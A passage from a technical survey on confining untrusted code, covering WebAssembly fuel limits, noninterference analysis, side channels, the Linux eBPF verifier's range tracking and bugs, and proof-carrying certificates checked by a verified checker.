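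This kind of memory safety protects everything outside the program from the program, but it does not protect the program's own data. *WANILLA* (Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game on an 8-by-8 board, written in C. Before changing a square, the program checks that both coordinates are below 8, but not that they are at least 0. A negative coordinate can therefore overwrite text elsewhere in the program's memory that the program later passes to a privileged function as trusted input. Every access stays inside the WebAssembly memory, so type soundness still holds. *AEGIS* (2025) runs C programs using MSWASM, a memory-safe variant of WebAssembly. Its soundness theorem states that well-typed programs never get stuck, where "stuck" also covers spatial memory errors (reads or writes outside an object's bounds). A trap counts as defined behaviour there too, so the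 theorem does not guarantee that a faulty program will finish its work.

### Fuel and the limits of counting steps

Type soundness allows a program to run forever, but the proof assistant Rocq accepts only functions that it can verify will terminate. Interpreters written in Rocq are therefore usually given a fuel counter. *Statically Typed Purely Functional Definitional Interpreters for Essentials of Programming Languages* (2026) states type soundness as the guarantee that, for any amount of fuel, a well-typed program either produces a value of its type or runs out of fuel.

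Fuel guarantees that every run of a virtual machine ends. If a run starts with F units of fuel and each step uses one, F − k units remain after k steps. This number cannot be negative, so the run takes at most F steps. The proof does not require analyzing the program's loops. The drawback is that the machine also stops some programs that would have finished a little later.

Limiting the number of steps limits work only if each step does a limited amount of work. Suppose the example machine had a tenth instruction, COPY, which copies n cells for one unit of fuel. The theorem k ≤ F would still hold, but F units would now allow a program to copy up to 64 × F cells. This bound grows with the size of the memory. A WebAssembly memory can have 4 GiB, and a single instruction can copy all of it. If every instruction used one unit, a guest with 1,000 units could make 250 such copies, each with three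 further instructions to supply its arguments, and move about a terabyte. If COPY uses 1 + n units instead, no guest can copy more than F cells in total. The machine must deduct these units before or during the copy so that it can stop a guest that has too little fuel.

Wasmtime now has charges of this kind. They apply per byte copied or filled and per page of memory requested, on top of the instruction's flat charge (Wasmtime, *Struct VariableOperatorCost*). In May 2026, *Move `table.copy` implementation to* (alexcrichton, 2026) moved the copying of function tables from host code into compiled guest code so that Wasmtime could check fuel during a long copy. *Test/adjust fuel consumption in bulk* (alexcrichton, 2026) then added tests that every such bulk instruction stops when the fuel runs out. Some instructions use fuel per byte and others per element, but a given program always uses the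 same amount of fuel.

The charge must also be based on the right quantity. *Abuse of CCP instruction to do cheap memo* (NinetyNineCrits, 2024) reported a fault in the Fuel blockchain's virtual machine. Its copy instruction charged for the length of the stored code it copied from, but a separate argument determined how many bytes it wrote. A check that the charge grows with some length would have missed this fault.

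Even a correct fuel count doesn't measure time. In *How to limit guest code execution* (matthew-a-thomas, 2026), a discussion on Wasmtime's issue tracker, the developer cfallin points out that the time an instruction takes varies widely, partly depending on whether its data is in the processor's cache. Wasmtime therefore offers a second mechanism, epochs. The host advances a shared counter at regular intervals, and the compiled code compares it with a deadline. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* puts the slowdown from epochs at around 10%. According to Wasmtime's *Struct Config*, programs run up to two or three times as fast with epochs as with fuel in some measurements, but the same program may stop at a different place each time. A host that needs reproducible results therefore has to use fuel.

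Neither fuel nor epochs limit the time spent in a host function. In the example machine's rules, CALL is one step and uses one unit, even if the host spends an hour on a database query. Wasmtime's developers explained to Parsons (2022), in *Fuel and async execution*, that Wasmtime works the same way unless the host function deducts more fuel itself. The host therefore has to set its own timeout in case a host function never returns.

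Host functions can also use memory on the guest's behalf. After two security advisories, alexcrichton added limits to how much data Wasmtime's standard host functions will copy or allocate for a guest. One of these is a separate fuel allowance for host calls, which resets at each call and so does not limit the total over many calls. The default limits are high, at around 2 GiB, to avoid breaking existing software. Fuel also does not limit how often a guest can start. *TrustMee* (2026), which uses Wasmtime's fuel to confine code that an attacker may have supplied, notes that a practical deployment may need separate controls on repeated runs.

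### Keeping secrets out of public outputs

A single run can show that a guest has left its memory or exceeded its fuel, but not that it has violated noninterference. If a guest outputs 7, checking whether the secret affected that output requires knowing what the guest would have output with a different secret, so a proof must compare pairs of runs.

A guest can leak a secret without ever copying it. In this program, cell 0 contains the secret and function 1 publishes its argument:

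```
0  PUSH 0
1  LOAD
2  JZ 6
3  PUSH 1
4  CALL 1
5  HALT
6  PUSH 0
7  CALL 1
8  HALT
```

The program publishes 0 if the secret is 0 and 1 otherwise. Both numbers are constants in the code, but the secret determines which one the program publishes, a kind of leak called an implicit flow.

Taint tracking, a common way to look for leaks, marks secret values and everything computed from them. To catch implicit flows, a tool can also mark every value that changes while a secret controls which instructions run. Scherer and colleagues use a known example to show that this is not enough. Two variables, x and l, start as true. If the secret h is true, the program sets x to false. Then, if x is still true, it sets l to false. At the end, l always equals h. When h is true, nothing changes l, so it stays unmarked. When h is false, x is never changed and stays unmarked, so the tool doesn't mark l when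 the program changes it, and it reports no leak in either case.

Their tool, Wanilla, is the first automatic, sound analysis of noninterference for WebAssembly that works without running the program. It adds taint marks to an existing analysis that computes which values each location may have. Where the paths of a secret-dependent branch meet again, Wanilla compares runs that started with the same public data. If a location has different values in two of these runs and is marked in either, Wanilla marks it in both. In the example, Wanilla therefore marks x after the first condition, which exposes the leak through l.

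The comparison also removes marks when the values agree. Another of the paper's examples is a program that handles a request that may contain a secret session number. If the number is present, the program authorises the request and overwrites the number with zeros. It then gives an untrusted logging function access to the whole memory. Simpler tools reject the program because the zeros were written under a secret condition. Wanilla accepts the program because it can determine that the number is zero in every run by the time of the logging.

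Scherer and colleagues prove that if two runs start with the same public data, finish, and differ at some location, Wanilla will mark that location. An unmarked public output therefore contains no secrets. The trusted base includes the solver Wanilla uses and Wanilla itself, which has about 3,000 lines of analysis rules and a similar amount of Java.

They evaluated Wanilla on three collections of programs. The first consists of 57 small WebAssembly modules with 311 test cases, written for the purpose and averaging 17 instructions. With the SMT solver Z3, it gave the right answer in every case. It also proved that all ten programs in a collection from RAPID, a more general tool, are free of leaks, taking under three seconds for each. RAPID gave no result for two of them.

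The third collection has 82 smart contracts and is used to test whether an attacker who can predict supposedly random numbers can influence payments. This is noninterference with untrusted data in place of secrets and payments in place of public outputs. 79 of the contracts could not have the problem, so the real test was the other three and one added contract. Wanilla gave the correct result on all four. An older analyser, Wassail, missed two implicit flows, and the random tester EOSFuzzer missed a fault that only a few input values trigger.

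These contracts have up to 16,538 instructions, and Z3 failed on some of the questions even after seven hours. Scherer and colleagues wrote a faster solver that approximates sets of values by ranges and took under four minutes for the largest contract. On the 311 small test cases, this solver raised 113 false alarms. It missed no leaks because it can only overestimate the possible values, but someone would have to examine each alarm by hand.

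Wanilla analyses one module at a time and makes cautious assumptions about functions from other modules. It also ignores information leaked by whether a program finishes. A guest that loops forever when a secret bit is 1 and halts when it is 0 would pass the analysis, although anyone waiting for the result learns the bit. Strict noninterference is sometimes too strong. A guest that checks a password has to reveal whether the guess was right, so its specification must permit that one flow.

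### Timing and speculative execution

The example machine's state has no clock and no cache, so none of the six statements can mention them. Fuel comes closest to a clock. In the following program, cell 0 is again secret:

```
0  PUSH 0
1  LOAD
2  JZ 5
3  PUSH 1
4  JZ 5
5  HALT
```

The program outputs nothing, so it satisfies noninterference. But it uses 4 units of fuel if the secret is 0 and 6 otherwise, so anyone who can see how much fuel it used can tell whether the secret is 0. On a real computer, someone may be able to tell by measuring the running time instead.

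A program can leak a secret through the processor's cache even if it always takes the same number of steps. For example, PUSH 0, LOAD, PUSH 63, AND, LOAD, HALT always takes six steps but uses part of the secret as an address. In a larger memory, that address would determine which data enters the cache. Another program that shares the cache could then get information about the secret by timing its own memory accesses.

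One way to cover such leaks is to extend the semantics so that each step also produces an observation. LOAD and STORE produce the address they use, and JZ produces whether it jumped. If obs(M) is the list of observations from a run starting with memory M, the new requirement is:

```
if M₁ and M₂ differ only in secret cells, then obs(M₁) = obs(M₂)
```

Both programs fail this test. A program that passes is called constant-time, although its running time may still depend on public data. The test rules out branching on secrets and accessing memory at addresses that depend on them. Wanilla's approval doesn't show that a program is constant-time, because the session program it accepts branches on whether a session number is present and would fail the test. On processors where the running time of some instructions, such as division, depends on their operands, the model must also treat those operands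 as observable.

Speculative execution is harder to model. When a processor reaches a branch whose condition is not yet known, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but changes to the cache remain. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit this behaviour. A bounds check is usually such a branch. If a guest attempts a LOAD with address 200, the processor may predict that the check will pass and briefly read the host's cell. If later instructions use that value as an address before the processor discards the results, they leave a trace of it in the cache. The proof of confinement remains valid because the guest traps in the semantics, but the semantics does not model speculation.

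A speculative semantics adds steps in which the machine takes the wrong side of a branch for a limited number of instructions and then rolls back. The rollback restores the program counter, the stack and the memory but keeps the observations, so the requirement on obs also covers secrets that only the discarded steps touched. In this model a bounds check alone is not enough, but applying AND 63 to the address before each access keeps even a LOAD on the wrong side of a branch within the guest's 64 cells. The value of the proof depends on how well the model matches the processor, and manufacturers publish only part of how their processors speculate.

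## Checking a program before it runs

The example machine checks every address when LOAD or STORE uses it. A host could instead examine the whole program once, while loading it, and reject it unless every address it can use is below 64. Both designs keep the guest inside its memory, but they have different drawbacks.

A run-time check is a comparison and a conditional jump. It is easy to get right and works for any program, but a LOAD inside a loop that runs a million times needs a million comparisons. A failed check also stops the guest partway through. That is usually acceptable for an agent's script, but a program inside an operating system kernel may be holding a lock that other code is waiting for.

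A load-time check adds nothing to a program's running time, and a program that fails is rejected before it has done anything. Loading takes longer, though usually not by much. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte measured an average of about 80 milliseconds per program for Linux's verifier (*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, 2026). The larger drawbacks are that the checker is a complicated piece of trusted code and that it rejects some safe programs.

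The rejections are unavoidable. No algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether it will ever access addresses outside its memory. The example machine is finite, so a validator could in principle try every run, but 256⁶⁴ possible starting memories are too many to test. A practical checker therefore has to approximate, and a sound one has to reject every program it cannot prove safe.

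### Types and stack height

WebAssembly checks stack use when a program loads and checks memory addresses while it runs. Its validator reads the code once, from beginning to end, and keeps a stack of types instead of values. When it reaches an instruction that pushes a 32-bit integer, it puts "32-bit integer" on this stack. At a 32-bit integer addition, it removes two such entries and adds one, and it rejects the program if either is missing or has another type.

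Jumps complicate this, because a program may arrive at the same instruction by two routes with different stacks. WebAssembly therefore has no jumps to arbitrary instructions. Its code consists of nested blocks and loops, each of which declares the types it takes and leaves. A jump can lead only to the end of a block that surrounds it or back to the start of a loop that surrounds it. The validator always knows which types the target expects and can compare them with its own stack on the spot, so one pass is enough. (Java's bytecode allows freer jumps, so its verifier needs either repeated passes or extra type declarations from the compiler.)

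All values in the example machine are bytes, so a validator for it would only have to track the height of the stack. Consider this program:

```
                height before the instruction
0  PUSH 0       0
1  LOAD         1
2  JZ 4         1
3  PUSH 5       0
4  HALT         0 after a jump, 1 otherwise
```

A validator that requires one stack height per instruction rejects the program at HALT, even though HALT works with any stack and the program is safe. This causes little trouble in practice because the rule is short and public, so compiler writers can follow it.

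If a program passes this check, the machine can skip every run-time test for a stack that is too short or too full. A compiler can also keep stack values in processor registers, since it knows the stack's height at every point. But the type "32-bit integer" doesn't show whether a number is a valid address, so WebAssembly still needs bounds checks at run time.

### Tracking the possible values

To do without bounds checks, a validator has to work out which addresses a program can produce. Abstract interpretation does this by running the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of the values themselves. For each of eBPF's eleven registers, Linux's verifier keeps an interval, which gives the lowest and highest possible values, and a tristate number, which records whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown.

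Suppose a validator for the example machine used both. The program below reads a byte that could be anything, turns it into an address and loads from there:

| Instructions | Bits of the top value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| PUSH 0, LOAD | ???????? | 0 to 255 |
| PUSH 60, AND | 00????00 | 0 to 60 |
| PUSH 3, ADD | 00????11 | 3 to 63 |
| LOAD | (accepted) | |

In binary, 60 is 00111100, so the AND clears the two highest and two lowest bits and leaves the others unknown. Adding 3 then sets the two lowest bits. The address must be one of 16 numbers (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 63), all of which are valid, so the LOAD needs no run-time check. If the program added 4 instead, the range would be 4 to 64, and the validator would correctly reject the program because a byte of 60 would lead to address 64.

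The kernel stores a tristate number as two ordinary numbers, *v* and *m*. A 1 in *m* marks an unknown bit, and *v* holds the known bits. For 00????11, *v* is 00000011 and *m* is 00111100. A number *x* fits the pattern if clearing the unknown bits leaves *v*:

```
x AND (NOT m) = v
```

Each description can express facts that the other cannot, so the verifier uses each to tighten the other. The best bit pattern for "5 to 11" is 0000????, which also allows 0 and 15, while an interval cannot express "multiples of 4". If a register's range is 2 to 6 and its last four bits are 01?0, with zeros above them, the value must be 4 or 6, so the lower bound rises to 4. Linux keeps five descriptions per register, the tristate number and four intervals. It needs four intervals because eBPF instructions can treat a number as signed or unsigned and can use all 64 bits or only the lower 32.

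The verifier also uses branches to narrow the range of values a register can hold. If the range is 5 to 15 and the program tests whether the value is above 10, the range becomes 11 to 15 on the path where the test succeeds. When either outcome is possible, the verifier follows both paths, so the number of paths can double at each branch. If it examines a million instructions without finishing, it stops and rejects the program.

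### A rule that is too narrow

Each instruction needs an abstract rule, which computes the description of the result from the descriptions of the inputs. Let *f* be the real operation, *g* its abstract rule and γ(*a*) the set of values that description *a* allows. The rule is sound if its result always includes the real one:

```
if x ∈ γ(a) and y ∈ γ(b), then f(x, y) ∈ γ(g(a, b))
```

Suppose somebody writes the interval rule for ADD by adding the lower bounds, adding the upper bounds and taking each sum modulo 256. This looks reasonable, since ADD itself wraps. It even gives the right answer for 200 to 250 plus 100, which is 44 to 94. But it fails on this program:

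```
                                  range of the top value
PUSH 0, LOAD, PUSH 200, AND       0 to 200
PUSH 1, LOAD, PUSH 100, AND       0 to 100
ADD                               0 to 44     (300 wraps to 44)
LOAD                              accepted
```

If cell 0 contains 200 and cell 1 contains 0, the address is 200. The machine has no run-time check, so the guest reads the host's memory. The rule went wrong because some of the sums wrap and others don't. The kernel's rule for unsigned 64-bit addition avoids this by recording that the result could be any number if either sum of bounds can overflow.

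A correct tristate number would not have prevented the bad LOAD. The real value has to fit every description the checker keeps of it, so the checker accepts an access if any one description rules out a bad address. One wrong description can therefore make the checker accept a bad access even when the others are correct.

Linux has had faults of this kind. *BeePL* (Priya, Besson and colleagues, 2026) lists ten published eBPF vulnerabilities, five of which involve mistakes about the lower 32 bits of a register. In one, the verifier relied on a test that a 64-bit divisor was not zero, but the instruction divided by only the lower 32 bits, which could still be zero.

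### Checking the verifier's rules with Agni

The eBPF verifier's rules are written in C, have no formal description, and change often. In Linux 5.19 (2022), the code that tracks values was about 2,100 lines long. A proof about a handwritten model would soon be out of date, so Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (*Verifying the Verifier*, 2023) built Agni, a tool that generates logical formulas from the kernel's source code.

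Agni handles one eBPF instruction at a time. For a 32-bit OR, for example, it does the following:

1. It compiles the verifier's C code into the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler.
2. It fixes the instruction code to "32-bit OR", so that LLVM's optimiser deletes the code for all other instructions, and merges the remaining functions into one. The result has no loops or recursion.
3. It translates each remaining operation into a formula about strings of bits, and each branch into a condition.
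4. It adds a formula for what the instruction really does and asks the SMT solver Z3 for an input that violates the soundness condition above, extended to all five descriptions.

If no such input exists, the rule is sound for every input. Agni covers 36 arithmetic, logic and jump instructions. It could check multiplication only for 8-bit numbers, because the 64-bit case was too hard for the solver.

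Agni checked 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19, and at first every version failed. Many of the failures were harmless. The kernel ends each operation with a shared step that uses each of the five descriptions to tighten the others, and some of the inputs that the solver found could never come out of that step. When Agni applied the step to the inputs first, versions 5.13 and later passed.

The older versions still failed, and 27 of the bugs responsible were previously unknown, although unrelated kernel changes had since fixed them. For about 97% of the failures, Agni also found a program of at most three instructions that triggered the failure, so almost all of them were real faults that a guest could have reached.

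Keeping this up as the kernel changed was difficult, because the formulas grew as developers made the shared step more precise. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues report in their September 2024 slides, *Agni*, that solving took 2.5 hours for version 4.14, 36 hours for 5.19 and several weeks for 6.4, and did not finish for 6.5 to 6.8. They then verified the shared step separately from the individual operations, since the combination is sound if both parts are. But some operations were sound only because of the shared step, so the researchers had to change the kernel's code, in version 6.10, to make each one sound by itself.

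Agni then began running daily on three development branches of the kernel, and solving times soon started to rise again. Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* lists the tool as part of the kernel's continuous integration, the automatic tests run on code changes. By November 2026, its soundness proofs extended to a release candidate of version 7.1.

The slides also describe a bug that Agni missed. It affected only a branch that no run could take, so it did not violate the soundness condition. A processor could still take that branch speculatively, so Agni now has an option to check both sides of a branch.

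### The verifier's defects and the limits on loading

Besides analyzing ranges, the verifier must track which registers hold pointers, what they point to and whether the program has released every resource it acquired. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes the soundness of the whole verifier as an open research problem, made harder by how much the verifier's code changes in every release.

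Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected 2,766 eBPF defects from 2016 to 2025, of which 520 were in the verifier. Most of these records are kernel changes that repaired something. Only 197 come from the public database of vulnerabilities, so the total mainly measures repairs and does not show how many defects an attacker could have used. The authors examined the causes of 642 defects in detail, including 114 in the verifier:

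| Kind of verifier defect | Number in the sample |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about numbers and ranges | 30 |
| Reasoning about pointers and types | 29 |
| Merging or skipping states during the analysis | 21 |
| Modelling what host functions do | 14 |
| Other implementation errors | 20 |

The first row, which covers the range rules that Agni checks, accounts for about a quarter of these 114 verifier defects. A vulnerability from 2022 belongs in the second row and would have existed even if every range rule had been sound. Some host functions return a pointer that may be null (pointing to nothing), and a program must test for this before doing arithmetic with the pointer. The verifier enforced this rule with a list of pointer types on which it forbade arithmetic. Version 5.8 of the kernel introduced a new type of nullable pointer, but nobody added it to the list. As a result, the verifier could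 record a register as zero when it held another number, and an attacker could use this error to read and write kernel memory.

Even a perfect verifier would leave most of the recorded defects in place, because two thirds of them (1,851) were in the runtime. Chen and colleagues count the host functions and the data structures that programs share with the kernel as part of the runtime.

Linux once let ordinary users load some kinds of eBPF program by default, with the verifier as the main barrier between their code and the kernel. Gupta (2021) proposed restricting loading to privileged processes by default, and the kernel's developers accepted the change. The stated reason was speculative execution attacks, which a correct verifier does not automatically prevent. Many Linux distributions had already taken the same step, according to the text of the change on Nexedi. In *Disable unprivileged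 BPF by default*, a report for Ubuntu, Cascardo gives the broader reason that many security issues had been found over the years, even though the kernel restricts and verifies the programs.

An administrator can lift the restriction or lock it in place until the computer restarts, according to kernel documentation quoted by Openwall (2025). For confining an agent's code, the restriction matters more than the defect counts because, with it, Linux's default settings no longer rely on the verifier alone to stop a hostile guest.

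### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

A sound checker rejects a safe program whenever its descriptions are too coarse to show that the program is safe. In the following program for the example machine, the last LOAD always uses address 0:

```
PUSH 0, LOAD, PUSH 128, AND
PUSH 0, LOAD, PUSH 128, AND
ADD, LOAD, HALT
```

Both ANDs use the same byte, so they both give 0 or both give 128. Their sum is always 0, because 128 + 128 wraps to 0. But the validator describes each value separately and does not record that the two are equal, so it has to allow for 0 + 128 and rejects the program. The program passes if the programmer adds PUSH 63, AND before the last LOAD. These instructions never change the address, but they take time on every run, much like the bounds check that the validator was supposed to make unnecessary.

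A verifier can also reject a program because of code that never runs. Suppose it has recorded a range of 0 to 15 for a register and a bit pattern of 1111, so the value must be 15. The program then tests whether the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated the test as one that might succeed and followed that path with a range of 0 to 10. The shared tightening step then raised the lower bound to 15, which left the impossible range "15 to 10". The verifier then recorded that the register could hold any value and kept checking the path. It could then reject the program for an error there.

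Bugs like this affected the kernel for more than three years. In one case, the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a networking system, when a machine restarted, and a cluster of computers lost its connections. Agni could not have found the problem because its soundness condition concerns only the real values that reach a branch. No real values reach an impossible branch, so any result satisfies the condition.

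Vishwanathan and colleagues (2026) propose detecting the contradiction before following the branch, by checking whether any number fits all five descriptions. Comparing only the lowest and highest values is not enough. For example, the lowest number that fits the pattern 00????11 is 3 and the highest is 63, so the pattern's range overlaps with the range 4 to 6, but 4, 5 and 6 don't fit the pattern.

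Their solution is an abstract step function. Given a description *a* and a number *z*, step(*a*, *z*) is the smallest number above *z* that *a* allows. A range from *L* to *U* then shares a number with *a* exactly when

```
L ∈ γ(a)   or   step(a, L) ≤ U
```

If the pattern is 00????11 and the range is 4 to 6, the first number from 4 upward that fits the pattern is 7. That is above 6, so the branch is impossible.

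The function finds the 7 without trying each number in turn. It copies the bits of 4, which is 00000100, into the unknown positions of the pattern and gets 00000111. If the copy is too small, the function increases the unknown bits as though they were adjacent. For the pattern 00????00 and the number 5, the copy gives 4 and the increase gives 8. If the copy is larger than necessary, the function clears some of the lower unknown bits. The whole procedure takes a fixed number of operations, even for 64-bit patterns with billions of possible values. The solver Z3 proved the 64-bit version correct, and a Lean proof developed with the language model Gemini 4 Argon covers numbers of any width.

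A test version of the kernel included the full check. It prevented five old bugs of this kind after the kernel's individual fixes for them were removed. Other tests used specially written programs with long loops on an impossible path. When the loop repeated 350,000 times, the ordinary verifier reached its limit of a million instructions and rejected the program, while the new one accepted it after examining ten instructions. The new verifier also accepted five other programs with unsafe operations on impossible paths, all of which the ordinary verifier had rejected.

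The check made hardly any difference on existing programs. Both verifiers gave the same verdict on all 5,563 test configurations from the kernel's own tests and from Cilium, and the new one took 1.48% longer on average. This is good evidence that the check does no damage, but the benefit appeared only in programs that were written to show it or that reproduced known bugs. Linux has adopted the step function for tristate numbers, and its developers use the function to tighten ranges.

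*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines how often rejections are the verifier's fault. The researchers collected 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's tests, and tried to reproduce each one with the same compiler and a 2025 kernel. The verifier rejected 235 of the programs. Developers fixed 191 of these by changing the source code, and the paper counts them as bugs in the program. The most common bug was using a number as an offset or length without first limiting its range. In the other 44 cases, or 19% of the rejections, the source code was correct. Fixing these required a change to the compiler's behaviour in 18 cases, the system's configuration in 14 and the verifier in 12.

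These figures probably understate how often the verifier has rejected safe programs. They leave out any report that couldn't be reproduced, which would rule out programs that an older verifier rejected but the newer one accepts. The kernel's tests also contain many programs that are meant to fail, which raises the share of real bugs.

The compiler cases show why programmers find the verifier hard to satisfy. In one, the source code set a pointer to one of two places in a network packet, depending on the packet's type, and checked that it was within bounds. The compiler merged the two branches in a way that made the verifier record a plain number where the program needed a pointer. WebAssembly's published typing rules specify exactly what the validator will accept. eBPF has no equivalent, and Priya and colleagues note that its safety rules exist only as an informal understanding among developers.

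The error messages don't help much either, because they show where the verifier stopped, not where it lost the information it needed. The most frequent message had nine possible causes. Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool, bpfix, that searches the verifier's log for the earlier point, and tested whether it helps language models repair rejected programs. Given the raw logs for 75 programs, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 at the first attempt and GLM 5.2 repaired 28. With bpfix's explanations, each repaired 38, which still left about half of the programs unrepaired.

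A more precise analysis would accept more programs, but each new rule adds trusted code, where a mistake could let an unsafe program through. *Keel* (2026) instead lets a rejected program come with a proof of its safety, which the kernel only has to check.

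## Letting a program bring its own proof

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996 as a way to add untrusted code to an operating system kernel without run-time checks. Finding a proof that a program is safe can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass. The party that wants the program to run therefore finds the proof, with any tools it likes, and the host only checks it. The host doesn't have to trust the program's author, the compiler or the tool that found the proof. If somebody tampers with the proof, the checker rejects it unless it still proves that the program is safe.

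For example, the validator for the example machine rejected a safe program that computes the same AND twice, adds the results and uses the sum as an address. A proof that this address is valid needs only four lines:

```
1  both ANDs give the same value x       same cell, same mask, no STORE in between
2  x is 0 or 128                         x is a byte AND 128
3  (x + x) mod 256 = 0                   0 + 0 = 0, and 128 + 128 wraps to 0
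4  the address is below 64               from line 3
```

The validator cannot find line 1. But a checker only has to confirm that each line of the proof follows from the program or from earlier lines, so it needs one rule for each kind of line.

### Two writes into an 800-byte buffer

*Keel* describes a real case of the same problem. An eBPF program stores two records in an 800-byte buffer, one directly after the other. It uses a host function, here shortened to get_stack(p, n), that writes at most n bytes starting at p and returns the number of bytes written, or a negative number if it fails:

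```
u = get_stack(buffer, 800)
if u < 0, stop
get_stack(buffer + u, 800 − u)
```

If the first record takes u bytes, the next one starts at byte u and may take at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. But Linux's verifier keeps separate intervals for the start and the length, each from 0 to 800. Their sum could be as high as 1600, so the verifier rejects the program, even though a write up to byte 1600 would require u to be 800 and 0 at the same time.

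The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed for Linux, lets such a program load. When a check fails, the verifier goes back over the instructions that affected the value and writes down exact formulas in place of ranges. For the buffer, they amount to this:

```
P (how the program got here)      0 ≤ u ≤ 800
C (what must hold)                u + (800 − u) ≤ 800
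condition sent to the solver      P and not C
```

The condition describes a run that reaches the write and goes past the end of the buffer. The kernel pauses its analysis and sends the condition to an SMT solver, cvc5, which runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. If no value of u satisfies the condition, the solver returns a certificate, which lists the steps that lead from the condition to a contradiction. The certificate for this program has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Many of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Without those, the argument is:

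```
1  u + (800 − u) = 800                        u cancels out
2  "the end is above 800" means 800 > 800     from line 1
3  800 > 800 is false                         calculation
4  P and not C                                assumption
5  the end is above 800                       part of line 4
6  contradiction                              from lines 2, 3 and 5
```

The kernel checks each step against one of 50 fixed rules, confirms that the assumption is the condition it sent, and resumes its analysis. In a later variant, the compiler finds the certificates in advance and stores them in the program file.

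Certificates can also show that a branch is impossible. In Sun's example, a program computes a number that can only be 0 or −134 and then tests whether it is −136. The value −136 fits every range and bit pattern the verifier has recorded, so even the improved check for impossible branches described in the previous section would not exclude it. The certificate that excludes it has 715 steps and is 17,244 bytes long.

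An earlier proposal, presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2021), a meeting of kernel developers, would have frozen the kernel's verifier and required applications to prove their programs safe. According to *Keel*, these proofs turned out to be very large and the project ended. BCF needs proofs only where the verifier's own analysis fails, which a later talk at the same conference (2026) calls a hybrid approach.

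With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. Replying on the kernel's mailing list, Starovoitov (2025, *Re*) noted that many of the failures in BCF's collection were similar and asked what gaps existed beyond the three examples in its paper. Sun (2025, *Re*) answered that the 512 remained from 1,588 files after removing those that the verifier analysed in the same way. A few code patterns may still account for much of the gain, and developers might be able to handle some of them with new verifier rules instead.

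### Thirteen bugs in the checker

BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, while Sun says solvers have more than 500,000. Sun also argues that the checker is easier to maintain than the verifier because its rules are independent of one another. But the checker is secure only if every rule is correct. If a certificate can prove one false statement, such as 0 = 1, the correct rules can derive a contradiction from it, and the certificate then appears to refute any condition, including one that describes a real out-of-bounds write.

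In 2026, researchers at Rutgers University formalised the checker and found 13 previously unknown bugs:

| Kind | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without any check | 1 | two kinds of step could state any equation |
| Unsound rules | 6 | a rule for reordering operands also reordered joined strings of bits, where order matters |
| Missing checks on a step's inputs | 4 | rules for true-or-false formulas also accepted numbers |
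| Memory errors | 2 | a search with room for 64 entries compared its size with a limit of 128 |

The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of the steps the kernel processed for the programs in BCF's evaluation. They included u + (800 − u) = 800, the central step of the buffer proof, which BCF's checker accepted without doing the algebra.

Sun had tested the checker on certificates from cvc5, and memory-error detection tools had found no errors. But a test that uses only valid certificates can't show whether the checker rejects invalid ones. BCF's exposure was limited because Sun submitted it as a request for comments and enabled it only for privileged users.

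One of the unsound rules shows how easily such a mistake can happen. Multiplication is hard for solvers, so the rule replaces a comparison of two products with a formula that has none:

```
y·a < x·a     becomes     y ≠ x  and  a ≠ 0  and  (y < x exactly when a > 0)
```

This is correct for ordinary integers. Multiplying by a positive number keeps the order of y and x, multiplying by a negative one reverses it, and the products are equal if a is 0 or y equals x. Signed 8-bit numbers, however, only go from −128 to 127. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2:

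```
left side     64 · 2 = 128, which wraps to −128, and −128 < 0      true
right side    64 < 0 is false, but 2 > 0 is true                   false
```

The full rule allows for this by first widening the numbers. The product of two 8-bit numbers can need 16 bits, so the rule is correct for them if they are widened to at least 16 bits. BCF's checker accepted the rule even with no widening. The researchers found the gap when they tried and failed to prove the rule in Lean.

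A failed proof revealed only one other bug. AI tools found six by comparing BCF's code with the new specification, random testing found two, and three were found through both methods. Writing an exact specification was therefore useful even before anyone had proved anything from it.

### A checker with its own proof

*Keel* replaces BCF's checker with a verified one that reads the same certificates. The new checker's specification is also a checker, written as a short Lean program. The researchers proved that if this program accepts a certificate, no values of the variables satisfy the condition.

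The proof uses induction over the steps of the certificate to show that every conclusion follows from the assumed condition, since each of the 50 rules preserves this property. If the last conclusion is a contradiction, the condition can never hold. One of the 50 rules applies entries from a table of 164 rewrite rules, each with its own proof. BCF's table lacked 13 of these entries, and adding them took 633 lines of Lean and no change to any C function.

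The Linux kernel cannot run Lean programs, so the researchers rewrote the checker in EmbC, a small subset of C that they defined in Lean. In EmbC's semantics, a program gets stuck if it does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. The refinement proof shows that the C checker never gets stuck, frees all the memory it allocates, and accepts a certificate only if the Lean checker does.

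This proof covers every permitted result of the seven kernel functions that the checker calls. For example, a request for memory may fail, and code that used the memory without testing for failure would get stuck. The C checker may still reject a safe program with a valid certificate when memory is short, but this never lets an unsafe program through.

An attacker could also write a certificate to keep the kernel busy. If each of 30 lines adds the formula on the previous line to itself, the last line represents a formula with 2³⁰ copies of the original, more than a billion. A checker that visited every copy could stall the machine.

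Keel prevents this with two budgets, one for work and one for memory, which work much like fuel. Both are proportional to the length of the input. Before any operation whose cost depends on the input, the checker deducts that cost from the budget, and it rejects the certificate if too little is left. Let W be the initial work budget, w the amount left, and R the largest number of machine steps that one unit of work can cover. The researchers proved that

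```
steps taken  ≤  R × (W − w) + a constant
```

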